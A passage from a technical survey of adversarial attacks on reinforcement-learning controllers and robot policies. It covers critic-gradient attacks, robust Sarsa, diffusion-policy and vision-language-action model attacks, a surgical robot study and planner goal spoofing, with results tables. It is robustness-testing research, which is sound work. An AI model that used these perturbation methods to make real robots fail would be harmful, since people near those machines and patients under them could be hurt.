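The critic receives the true state s, while the controller receives the perturbed observation s′. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik's group instead computed the gradient of Q(s′, μ(s′)), which gives the critic the perturbed observation too. That gradient includes an extra term for how the critic's value changes with the state, although the attack changes only the observation. Pattanaik's group then ran a random search that scored its candidates at the true state, which partly corrected the error. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected gradient made the attack more successful.

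The extra term can reverse the direction of the attack. In the example, the correct gradient of Q with respect to the reading is about 17.9, so the attacker lowers the reading and finds the harmful action. If the critic also lowers its estimate by 30 for every unit increase in the reading, because larger readings mean a worse situation, the uncorrected gradient becomes 17.9 − 30 = −12.1. The attacker then raises the reading, and the controller takes the nearly harmless action 0.664.

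FGM_QAC, the other gradient attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks*, also uses the corrected form. It keeps the critic's observation fixed at its true value, backpropagates the critic's gradient through the controller, and takes one step of a chosen L2 length.

The corrected gradient can also be zero. DDPG trains the controller to output the action with the highest critic value. If training succeeded completely and that action lay inside the allowed range, ∇_a Q would be zero at the clean action, and the critic attack would have a zero gradient there, just as the squared deviation does. In practice, training leaves a small error, so the gradient is rarely zero, but its direction may mostly reflect that error. A random start is therefore worthwhile here too.

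PPO raises a further difficulty because its critic, like A3C's, estimates only the value V(s) of a state. Attackers have tried to minimise V(s′), which finds an observation that suggests the controller is in a bad state, but the controller may respond with an action that is good in the real state. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested such attacks on PPO controllers for two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, and found that they needed ε of at least 0.2 to work well. Attacks that measure the action directly did much more damage to Humanoid at 0.075, as the results below show.

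### Saturated outputs, clipping and unlike actuators

Many controllers pass their outputs through tanh to keep them between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is almost zero when its input is large. At an input of 5, the output is 0.9999 and the slope is 0.00018. A signed step still works with such a small gradient if the controller has only one output, but if it has several, the saturated one contributes almost nothing to the direction of the attack. Above an input of about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, and the computed slope is usually exactly zero.

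One remedy is to attack the value before the tanh, because its gradient doesn't vanish when the tanh saturates. However, a large change in this value can have almost no effect on the action. Moving it from 10 to 6, for example, leaves the action at practically 1. The tester should therefore use this value to choose the direction of the perturbation, but judge the attack by the action sent to the robot. A saturated output may also actually be hard to change, so a zero gradient here doesn't show whether the controller is robust.

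Clipping creates a similar problem outside the network. Suppose a Gaussian controller outputs a mean torque of 1.3, which the program clips to the actuator's limit of 1. If an attack raises the mean to 2.5, the squared deviation is 1.44, but the clipped mean torque is still 1. If the tester includes the clipping step in the loss, the gradient is zero whenever the output is beyond the limit. A safer method computes the gradient from the unclipped output and chooses among the candidate perturbations by comparing clipped actions.

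Actuator commands with different units need scaling, just as sensor readings do. If a car's controller outputs a steering angle between −0.5 and 0.5 radians and a throttle between 0 and 100 percent, an unscaled squared deviation mostly measures the change in throttle. Dividing each output by its range makes the deviations comparable in size but does not account for their effects on the car. A small steering error at high speed can matter more than a large throttle error, and only a loss based on return can capture that.

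### The robust Sarsa attack

A critic attack depends on the quality of the critic, and, as with discrete controllers, training on clean observations may provide little data on harmful actions. Zhang and colleagues add that the critic may be poorly trained, its output may change sharply with tiny changes in the action, or its gradients may be useless. In all of these cases the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the controller's robustness.

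Their answer is to train a new critic for the attack. The controller's weights stay fixed, so the tester can run it in the simulator, record what happens and learn the value of its actions with a method similar to Sarsa, a standard algorithm for this task. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r, the next state s⁺ and the next action a⁺. Training minimises

Σ [r + γQ(s⁺, a⁺) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max_{â ∈ B(a)} [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

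where γ is the discount factor. The first sum makes the value of an action agree with the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the next step. The second penalises a critic whose value changes sharply within a small box B(a) around the action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a box that extends 0.05 to either side when actions run from 0 to 1. They start with a box of zero size and enlarge it during training, and they use a proven upper bound on the second sum in place of an exact maximum.

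The penalty removes spurious slopes that would send the attack in the wrong direction. It adds no data about unusual actions, because the recordings still come from unattacked runs. If λ is too large, the critic becomes nearly flat and contains little information about which actions are worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore train critics with several values of λ and report the one whose attack gives the lowest return. The procedure needs many simulator runs, but it does not need the critic from the controller's own training, so it works on controllers trained with PPO.

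They also combine robust Sarsa with MAD by minimising

w Q(s, μ(s′)) − (1 − w) D_KL

The paper states that w is typically close to 1 because the critic's values may be much larger than the action differences. But under the formula, balancing the two parts requires a smaller w when the critic's values are larger. A tester can avoid the confusion by comparing the sizes of the two gradients.

### Results on simulated robots in 2020

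Zhang and colleagues tested these attacks on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the table, "critic" means an attack on Q for DDPG controllers and on V for PPO controllers. Each return is an average over 50 episodes, and ε is in standard deviations of each reading. Returns in Reacher are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller and task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa with MAD |
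|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
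| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |

The number of steps matters for reproducing results like these. When Zhang and colleagues maximised the action difference during training, they used 10 steps of size ε/10 for PPO and 5 steps of size ε/5 for DDPG. In both cases the step sizes add up to exactly ε, which is the weak setting described in the section on PGD.

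Testing with only one attack can make a controller look much more robust than it is. On Inverted Pendulum, random noise, the critic attack and MAD all left the controller with a perfect return of 1,000, while robust Sarsa cut it to 92. The reason may be that MAD changes the action without regard to direction. If it pushes the cart left at one step and right at the next, the pushes partly cancel, whereas an attack guided by return can keep pushing the pole towards a fall.

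MAD did more damage than robust Sarsa on Ant and Reacher, but much less on both versions of Hopper and Walker2d. Some smaller differences may be due to chance. On the DDPG Hopper, average returns over 50 episodes differed by 241 between the critic attack and MAD, but both standard deviations were above 1,000, so this is weak evidence that either attack is stronger.

The combined attack was also much weaker than robust Sarsa alone on the DDPG controllers for Hopper and Inverted Pendulum. Setting w = 1 turns the combined attack into robust Sarsa, so a complete search over w with the same critic should never do noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights, but apparently none close enough to 1 for these two controllers. They measure robustness by the lowest return over all five attacks, which protects against gaps in the search.

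To check whether the penalty on the critic was necessary, they repeated the attack without it.

| Controller and task | Sarsa without the penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1,362 | 606 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 | −21.7 |
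| DDPG, Walker2d | 951 | 959 |

The penalty made the attack much stronger in five of the eight cases and weaker on Humanoid and Reacher, so a tester should also try λ = 0. For the PPO Hopper, the paper reports the same robust Sarsa return in this comparison and in the main results, but it gives the budget as 0.05 here and 0.075 there. Anyone repeating the experiment should run both budgets.

The choice of attack matters most for controllers trained to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper controller with a penalty on changes in its action. Its return fell 7% under MAD, from 3,704 to 3,443, but 67% under robust Sarsa, to 1,236. Training penalised the same quantity that MAD maximises, so this controller is best prepared for MAD.

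### Stronger attacks and recent work

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) soon developed a stronger attack than robust Sarsa. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, they trained a second neural network to perturb the observations, rewarding it whenever the controller lost reward. This attacker needs no gradients from the controller. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, robust Sarsa made the robots fail with a small positive return, less than a tenth of normal, while the learned attacker made them move backwards and earn a large negative return. Gradient attacks on a single action can therefore look devastating and still miss much worse failures.

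*Reward-Preserving Attacks* (2026) varies the size of the perturbation at each step. On a SAC controller for HalfCheetah, FGM_QAC supplies the direction, and another critic estimates the return for each possible size up to an L2 limit of 0.3. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so a perturbation at the limit, spread evenly, would change each one by about 0.07. The attack considers 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before. It finds the largest size that should preserve a chosen fraction of the return that the full-sized attack would remove, then usually draws a smaller one.

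Schott's group trained this critic on episodes with perturbations of many sizes, unlike the critics trained only on clean data. When they set the attack to preserve less of the return, it used larger perturbations on average and the controller's return fell. Performance was close to normal when they set it to preserve nearly all of the return. The critic's estimates were therefore accurate enough to control how much harm the attack did, at least for this one controller.

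## Attacking robot policies that act from camera images

Many recent robot controllers turn one camera image into a sequence of actions, and some need dozens of network passes to compute it. FGSM and PGD still work on these controllers, but the tester has to decide which actions to include in the attack loss and how to propagate gradients from those actions back to the image.

Most of these controllers learn by behaviour cloning, which trains them to reproduce a human expert's recorded actions. This training uses no rewards and produces no critic, so the tester can use only deviation and target losses. An action-chunking transformer (ACT) outputs a block of future actions in one pass. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible action sequence remains. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction as input, and builds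 on a large network already trained on images and text.

A controller often executes only the first part of its predicted action sequence before it takes a new image. If it predicts 16 actions and executes the first eight, a deviation loss over all 16 can rise because of the last eight, which the robot never carries out. The loss should therefore cover only the executed actions. The attacker also needs to perturb only the images that the controller reads, and the controller cannot correct a bad sequence until the next image arrives.

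### Gradients through a diffusion policy

Let s be the image and a_K a sequence of pure Gaussian noise. A diffusion policy computes its actions by repeating

a_{k−1} = c_k (a_k − λ_k n(a_k, k, s) + σ_k ξ)

from k = K down to 1. The network n estimates the noise still present in the sequence, ξ is fresh random noise, and c_k, λ_k and σ_k are fixed constants. The image enters at every step, so the exact gradient has to pass back through K copies of the network.

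The randomness also means that two runs on the same clean image give different actions, so the squared deviation between them is not zero. At the clean image, the average gradient of this loss points towards images that make the actions more variable rather than shift them in a consistent direction. If the tester fixes the random numbers, the loss has its usual zero gradient at the clean image.

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, avoided the long chain by attacking the noise estimate itself. They take a good action sequence a₀ from the controller, add noise e of a randomly chosen level k, and compute

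L = ‖n(a₀ + e, k, s′) − e‖²

The untargeted attack raises this error. The targeted attack replaces a₀ with the attacker's chosen sequence and lowers the error, so that the network treats that sequence as plausible. In both attacks, each PGD step needs only one pass through the network n.

The comparison of this loss with the exact gradient used Lift, a task in which a simulated arm picks up a block. All the attacks used ε = 0.03 and 50 steps of size ε/16. The eight-step chain uses DDIM, a sampler that takes fewer, larger denoising steps.

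| Gradient computed through | Time per attack (untargeted, targeted) | Success under untargeted attack | Success under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full denoising chain | 70 s, 67 s | 100% | 52% |
| An eight-step chain | 6.5 s, 5.8 s | 90% | 24% |
| One noise estimate | 1.8 s, 1.3 s | 62% | 2% |

The gradient that took the least computation also gave the strongest attack, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the sampled actions. The weak gradient of the deviation loss at the clean image may be part of the reason, because the targeted attacks don't have that problem and did much better with the same chain. The targeted attacks aimed to set every action to the same extreme value, so they also pushed the arm the same way at every step.

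The noise-estimate loss needs many steps because each step samples only one noise level and one draw of noise. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 20 to 50 and kept the combined length of the steps at 2ε, the controller's success rate on Lift fell from 94% to 80% to 66%. On harder tasks, such as hanging a tool or fitting a nut over a peg, the controllers never succeeded under the untargeted attack, while random noise lowered their success rates by at most ten percentage points in most cases. All of these tests ran in simulation, where the robot can wait while the attack runs.

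### Training losses as attack losses

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of behaviour-cloned controller by increasing the loss each was trained to minimise. That loss measures how far the controller's action is from the expert's recorded action, not from the controller's own action on the clean image, so its gradient at the clean image is rarely zero. The method needs recordings with expert actions, which suits their attack because they computed one fixed perturbation from the recordings and added it to every frame. The perturbation budget was 16/256, about twice that of Chen and colleagues.

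| Controller | Loss that the attack raises | Lift, success before and after | Can, success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | squared error | 97%, 7% | 76%, 0% |
| LSTM-GMM, a network with memory | negative log-likelihood of the expert action | 95%, 0% | 90%, 5% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | negative log-probability of the expert action among sampled alternatives | 76%, 69% | 2%, 1% |
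| Diffusion policy | error of the noise estimate | 100%, 47% | 97%, 0% |
| VQ-BeT, a transformer | error in the action codes plus a correction term | 100%, 41% | 97%, 1% |

Implicit behaviour cloning looks robust on Lift, where the arm lifts a cube, and Kalra and colleagues suggest that its random sampling of candidate actions protects it. On Can, where the arm has to move a soda can into a small bin and has less room for error, it fails even without an attack. The comparison therefore uses only one task, and it tests only one fixed perturbation. PGD computed separately for each image might do more damage.

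### Vision-language-action models

Several vision-language-action (VLA) models divide the range of each action into 256 bins and predict a bin the way a language model predicts a word. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that pushes the model into the next bin causes a misclassification but barely moves the arm. Cross-entropy treats all wrong bins alike, so they instead compute a soft action, the average of the bin values weighted by the model's probabilities, and push it towards the farther end of the range.

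An attack can change the soft action a lot without changing the action the robot executes. If the attack moves 40% of the probability to the far end and leaves 60% on the original bin, a model that picks the most likely bin acts as before. As with saturated outputs, the tester should use the soft action only for the gradient and judge the attack by the chosen bin.

Software can also block the gradient before it reaches the image. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) describes PGD tests on OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The model's standard preprocessing converts the input to an ordinary image object, which gradients cannot pass through, so the researchers had to rebuild that stage. They also ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about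 one pixel level. If the attack stores the image in this format on a 0 to 1 scale, steps smaller than half a level are lost to rounding for bright pixels, so the perturbation should be stored in 32-bit numbers.

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) compared FGSM with 10-step PGD on three models that control a simulated arm. OpenVLA-OFT acts without intermediate reasoning, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan in words before acting, and RD-VLA passes its internal state through the same layers 12 times. Each PGD step was ε/4, so ten steps were enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations. They measured each success rate over 600 episodes of LIBERO, a set of household manipulation tasks.

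| Model | No attack | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 75.5% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 87.7% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The robustness ranking depends on the attack. At 8/255, OpenVLA-OFT appears the most robust model by a wide margin under FGSM, but PGD cuts its success rate to well under half of DeepThinkVLA's. Doubling the budget hardly changed the effect of FGSM on OpenVLA-OFT, which is a sign of overshooting, and Trinh and colleagues likewise suspect curvature in the loss. The FGSM figures for RD-VLA understate its weakness because the researchers computed the perturbations on DeepThinkVLA. For PGD, they computed RD-VLA's own gradient through all 12 passes, saving memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward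 pass.

DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% may be too favourable. The attack loss was the cross-entropy against the action tokens the model chose on the clean image, and the attack held the written plan fixed while computing the gradient. The model then wrote a new plan from the perturbed image, so the gradient missed any effect the image could have on the action through the plan. The study also has only one model of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from differences in size, training data and output format.

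Much of the other work on VLA models uses visible objects rather than small changes to every pixel. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a textured sphere three centimetres wide lowered the success of two models, RDT and π0, by 31% to 40% on average, and RDT's diffusion-based design gave it no advantage. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested a detector against seven adversarial patch attacks. The detector raised task success rates from 10% or less to between 42% and 75%. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so these results give little information about attacks with an L-infinity budget of a few levels.

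### A physical test on surgical tasks

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The trials took place in a laboratory on phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for tissue. No hospital uses learned controllers like these yet. In the debridement task, the robot picks a piece of foam off a soft surface and drops it into a container. In the suturing task, it pushes a needle through a raised artificial wound.

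Jin and colleagues trained ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0 on 80 recorded demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing. Each controller received a 224-by-224-pixel image and the robot's joint readings. The attacker had full access to the weights but could change only the image. The disruptive attacks raised the squared deviation from the controller's action on the unaltered image. Besides PGD, they tested random noise, a fixed perturbation, and a photometric attack, in which a small trained network alters each image to resemble a change in lighting. The table gives successes in 10 trials.

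| Task and attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, none | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Debridement, random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Debridement, fixed perturbation | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Debridement, PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, photometric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, none | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Suturing, random noise | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Suturing, fixed perturbation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Suturing, PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
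| Suturing, photometric | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.31, so zero successes in 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). PGD's effect is still clear, because none of the 60 trials under PGD across the two tasks succeeded. The fixed perturbation's effect on ACT in debridement is unclear, because a gap at least as large as the one between nine and six successes would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

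In debridement, PGD took 84 milliseconds per image for ACT, 4.6 seconds for Diffusion Policy and 3.1 seconds for π0. It took slightly longer in suturing. The photometric attack needed less than 20 milliseconds in every case. At several seconds per image, PGD slows the robot visibly. Jin and colleagues report no trials with clean images and the same delay, so the delay could in principle have contributed to the failures, although the foam does not move while the robot waits. They also do not report PGD's budget, step size or number of steps, so nobody can reproduce the attack exactly or compare its strength with that of other attacks.

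### Disruption without control

Jin and colleagues also used PGD to try to steer the robot towards a target action, defined as the clean action plus a chosen offset. They measured how far the chosen joint moved in the intended direction, as a percentage of its original action. In debridement, the figures were 0.8% for ACT, −1.1% for Diffusion Policy and −0.6% for π0, where negative means the joint moved the wrong way. In suturing, all three were within 0.3% of zero. The attacks failed to steer the robot, but it still succeeded at its task at most two times in 10.

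The photometric attack did somewhat better, with 1.9% to 4.6% in debridement and less than 1% in suturing, where the phantom resists the instrument. Such small biases can add up over many steps. PGD may have failed to steer these controllers partly because of its settings, which are unreported, so its failure does not prove that small perturbations cannot steer them.

An attacker can control a robot with a visible patch. In a laboratory test in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch in the camera's view made a real robot arm take a chosen action and hold it. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

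### Human detection and two defences

Jin and colleagues showed recordings of attacked debridement runs to nine students from their laboratory, who pressed a key when they noticed anything abnormal. The students reacted on average 1.8 seconds after a PGD attack began, by which time the instrument had strayed 12 millimetres from its path in a clean run. The figures were 5.2 seconds and 43 millimetres for a photometric attack, and 6.3 seconds and 12 millimetres for a fixed perturbation. The students caught PGD quickly because the video slowed down, so a faster implementation might go unnoticed for longer. The experiment was informal, and the students knew they were looking for faults. A busy surgeon might take longer to react, or might recognise a wrong movement sooner.

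The researchers tested two defences, both with ACT on debridement. One, JPEG compression at quality 75, discards fine detail, including part of a small perturbation. It raised successes from six to eight out of 10 under the fixed perturbation and from zero to three under PGD, but did not help against the photometric attack. Chance could explain either improvement. The attacks also did not account for the compression, as a better-informed attacker's would.

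The other defence trained the controller on perturbed images and penalised changes in its action. Without an attack, this defence reduced the controller's successes from nine to three in 10, mostly because the robot grasped imprecisely. That drop was about as large as a moderate attack would cause. The defended controller succeeded three times under the fixed perturbation, twice under PGD and never under the photometric attack. The researchers had chosen the mildest of three penalty strengths because the stronger ones reduced clean performance further.

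### Attacking a planner's goal image

Some robots choose actions by planning with a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. One such model, LeWorldModel, encodes the current camera image and a picture of the desired result, each as a list of 192 numbers. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded goal. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked the goal picture. They rendered the same scene with one object moved, encoded it, and used PGD to find a small change to the real goal picture that gave it nearly the same encoding as the altered scene. This requires differentiating only the encoder, not the search.

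The PGD attack begins at a random point and takes 100 signed steps of ε/10, which add up to 10ε. It then rounds every pixel to a whole level and takes 20 more steps of one level each, keeping the closest match found. The resulting image can therefore be stored in 8 bits without changing. Attacking one image takes 0.46 seconds on a graphics processor. With ε = 4/255, the full schedule made the encoder register the object nearer to the false position than to the true one in 73% of scenes. The rate was 70% with a schedule of 20 and 5 steps, and 57% with 5 and 5 steps.

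In Push-T, the planner pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. Over 300 simulated episodes, its success rate fell from 87.0% to 32.3% at ε = 4/255 and 21.3% at 8/255, while random noise at 8/255 left it at 87.7%. Giving the planner an unperturbed picture of the false goal reduced success to 18.3%, so the attack came close to its maximum possible effect. At 8/255, the block ended nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes. The attack came much closer to controlling the robot than PGD did with the surgical robot, probably because the planner keeps correcting its course towards the false goal. Perturbing the live camera images instead was about as damaging, with 35.3% success at 4/255.

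LeWorldModel has a built-in check that compares each predicted encoding with the next camera image. The check cannot detect a false goal because the model never predicts the goal image.

The attack did less harm in Cube, a task in which an arm moves a cube. Success fell from 70.0% to 53.2% at 8/255. The encoder was just as easy to fool, but in 73% of episodes the cube already started close enough to the goal. In the remaining 67 episodes, success fell from 38.8% to 28.4%, which could be due to chance.

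Rendering the target picture can distort the results. In Reacher, a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, the renderer used by Bhosikar and colleagues drew the floor pattern in a slightly different place from the training images. Replacing the goal picture with a render of the same arm position, without any attack, cut success from 56.0% to 27.3%. They therefore took their Reacher targets from real frames in the dataset. A tester who renders false goals should first run the planner on a re-rendered true goal.

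## Running the attack through a whole control episode

PGD as described so far chooses a perturbation for one observation, and the tester reruns PGD at every step of the episode. The tester usually wants to find the lowest return the attack can cause, and making each action as wrong as possible does not necessarily produce it.

### Why large action errors can do little harm

Suppose a controller keeps a cart at position 0. At each step it reads the position x and moves the cart by −0.5x, which halves any displacement. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.1 in either direction changes each action by 0.05. The squared deviation from the clean action is 0.0025 in both directions, but the cart's long-run position depends on the order of the shifts.

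| Direction of the shift | Long-run displacement | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| Random at each step | anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0033 |
| Alternating | 0.033, on alternate sides | 0.0011 |

If the reward is −x², the constant shift reduces it nine times as much as the alternating one. The squared-deviation loss is the same for both, so PGD's direction depends on a new random start at each step, and the attack does only a third of the possible damage.

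Feedback also corrects errors. When the attack on the cart stops, the displacement halves at every step and is almost gone after ten. In systems without this correction, an early error can lead to worse ones. For example, a vehicle that has drifted out of its lane may meet obstacles it would otherwise have avoided. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that perturbations compound along the trajectory in control tasks, unlike in classification.

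The timing of an error also matters. In the Pong example in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the score. One at step 84, when the ball was close, made the controller move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball.

### The best attack as a decision problem

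For a fixed controller, finding the best attack is a decision problem that reinforcement learning can solve. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the state-adversarial decision process introduced in the first section. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a perturbed observation s′ from the allowed set B(s). The controller acts on s′, the environment moves to its next state s⁺, and the attacker receives the negative of the controller's reward. Because the controller's weights are fixed, the attacker can treat the controller as part of the environment.

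The lowest return that any attacker can force from state s, written V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min_{s′ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|s′) Σ_{s⁺} p(s⁺|s, a) [R(s, a, s⁺) + γV(s⁺)]

Here π(a|s′) is the probability that the controller takes action a after receiving s′, p gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the correct values, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, the error halves within about 69 rounds. This calculation is practical only for small problems because it must cover every state.

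The V(s⁺) on the right is the return under continued attack. The critics in the section on continuous actions learn from unattacked runs, so they estimate the return if the attack stops after the current step. Suppose an attacker can make a robot on a ledge either pause, which reduces the return by 1, or step towards the edge. After a step towards the edge, the unattacked controller would step back, which reduces the return by 0.2. An accurate critic trained on unattacked runs therefore estimates a lower return for the pause, and PGD using that critic would choose the pause every time. If the attack continued, two more steps would take the robot over the edge and reduce the return by 50.

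This weakness can also occur in controllers that are not neural networks. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 in a small grid world, where the controller was a table of the best move for each cell. An optimal attacker made the controller run into a trap repeatedly by reporting a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The paper gives the resulting return as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because the discounted return cannot fall below −10 with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and penalty of 1 per trap.

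The controller's problem is harder than the attacker's. Without an attacker, some deterministic controller is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example where this fails under attack. The best ordinary controller earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns some reward because false observations don't affect it. No controller in the example is best in every state, so improving the worst case in one state makes it worse in another.

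### How much return an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. If D is the largest total variation distance between the controller's action distributions on a clean observation and on any allowed perturbation of it, then

loss of return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R| · D

The total variation distance between two action distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same action.

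At γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D is about 19,800 times the largest reward. It is this large because roughly 100 steps count towards the return, the attacker can cause an error at each of them, and each error can affect the rewards of about 100 later steps. But the discounted return lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. D is a maximum over all states, including those the controller never visits.

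For a controller with one Gaussian action and a fixed spread, a D of 1% means that no perturbation moves the mean by more than 0.025 standard deviations. For a DQN, D is 1 if a perturbation can change the action in any state. The bound therefore certifies something only if no perturbation can change any action, and the loss is then obviously zero.

The theorem gives a reason to train controllers whose actions change little under attack, and Zhang and colleagues derived their MAD attack from it. But raising an upper limit on the loss doesn't necessarily raise the loss itself, which helps explain why MAD hardly affected their Walker2d controller while robust Sarsa cut its return by 80%.

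### Choosing when to attack

The simplest way to look beyond a single step is to attack only at important moments. Kos and Song perturbed Pong frames with FGSM at ε = 0.001 only when the controller's critic estimated a value above 1.4, which suggested that the controller was about to score. This attack was very effective with about 120 perturbations per episode, while perturbing every tenth frame, for a total of 125, did little harm.

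Lin and colleagues measured how much the controller's choice mattered at each step by the difference in probability between its most and least likely actions. They attacked when this difference exceeded a threshold, and tried to make the controller take its least likely action. They computed each perturbation with the Carlini-Wagner method, not PGD, under an L-infinity limit of 0.007. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

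For DQN controllers, the probabilities came from a softmax with a temperature of 1, so the reward scale affects the result, as it does with the cross-entropy loss. A threshold that works for one controller may select every step or none for another.

Timing the attack suits an attacker who wants to avoid detection or can intervene only occasionally. A tester looking for the worst case has no reason to limit the number of attacked steps, because an attacker allowed to perturb every observation can still leave some unchanged. The timing measure can still help with diagnosis by identifying the steps that determine an episode's outcome.

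### Planning towards a bad state

Lin and colleagues' second attack steers the controller towards a chosen state. It needs a model that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions, and repeats these steps:

1. Sample 2,000 action sequences and predict where each would lead.
2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, fit a new sampling distribution to them, and sample again.
3. After several rounds, take the best sequence and perturb the current observation so that the controller takes its first action.
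4. Plan again from the state that follows, in case the perturbation failed.

In three of five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The researchers generated their targets by playing random actions, so some may have been close to states the game would have reached without the attack.

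In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng et al. (2020) used planning to attack simulated robots. Their attack learns a model of the dynamics, then uses it to choose perturbations. They report that on four tasks, including a walker and a humanoid, this attack reduced performance and drove the robots into unsafe states much more effectively than attacks without a model.

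### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A learned attacker doesn't need a model because it trains in the simulator. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method (see the section on continuous actions), the attacking network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. PPO trains this network as it would any controller, but the tester has to train a new attacker for each controller and each ε.

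The attacker's network must output one number per input value. Hopper needs only eleven, but an Atari controller needs 28,224, which makes learning slow. Sun, Zheng and colleagues reduced the problem with PA-AD, an attack described in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) that combines a director and an actor. The director is a network that learns, by reinforcement learning across steps, which way to push the controller's behaviour. Within each step, the actor uses the controller's gradients, through an attack such as PGD, to find a perturbation that pushes the behaviour as far as possible in that direction. For a DQN, the director picks an action and the actor runs a targeted attack with a margin loss. For a robot, the director outputs a target action vector and the actor minimises the distance to it.

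Sun and colleagues proved that this division does not weaken the attack if both parts reach their exact optimum. They compared the attacks on PPO controllers for four simulated robots, averaging returns over 50 episodes.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
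| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
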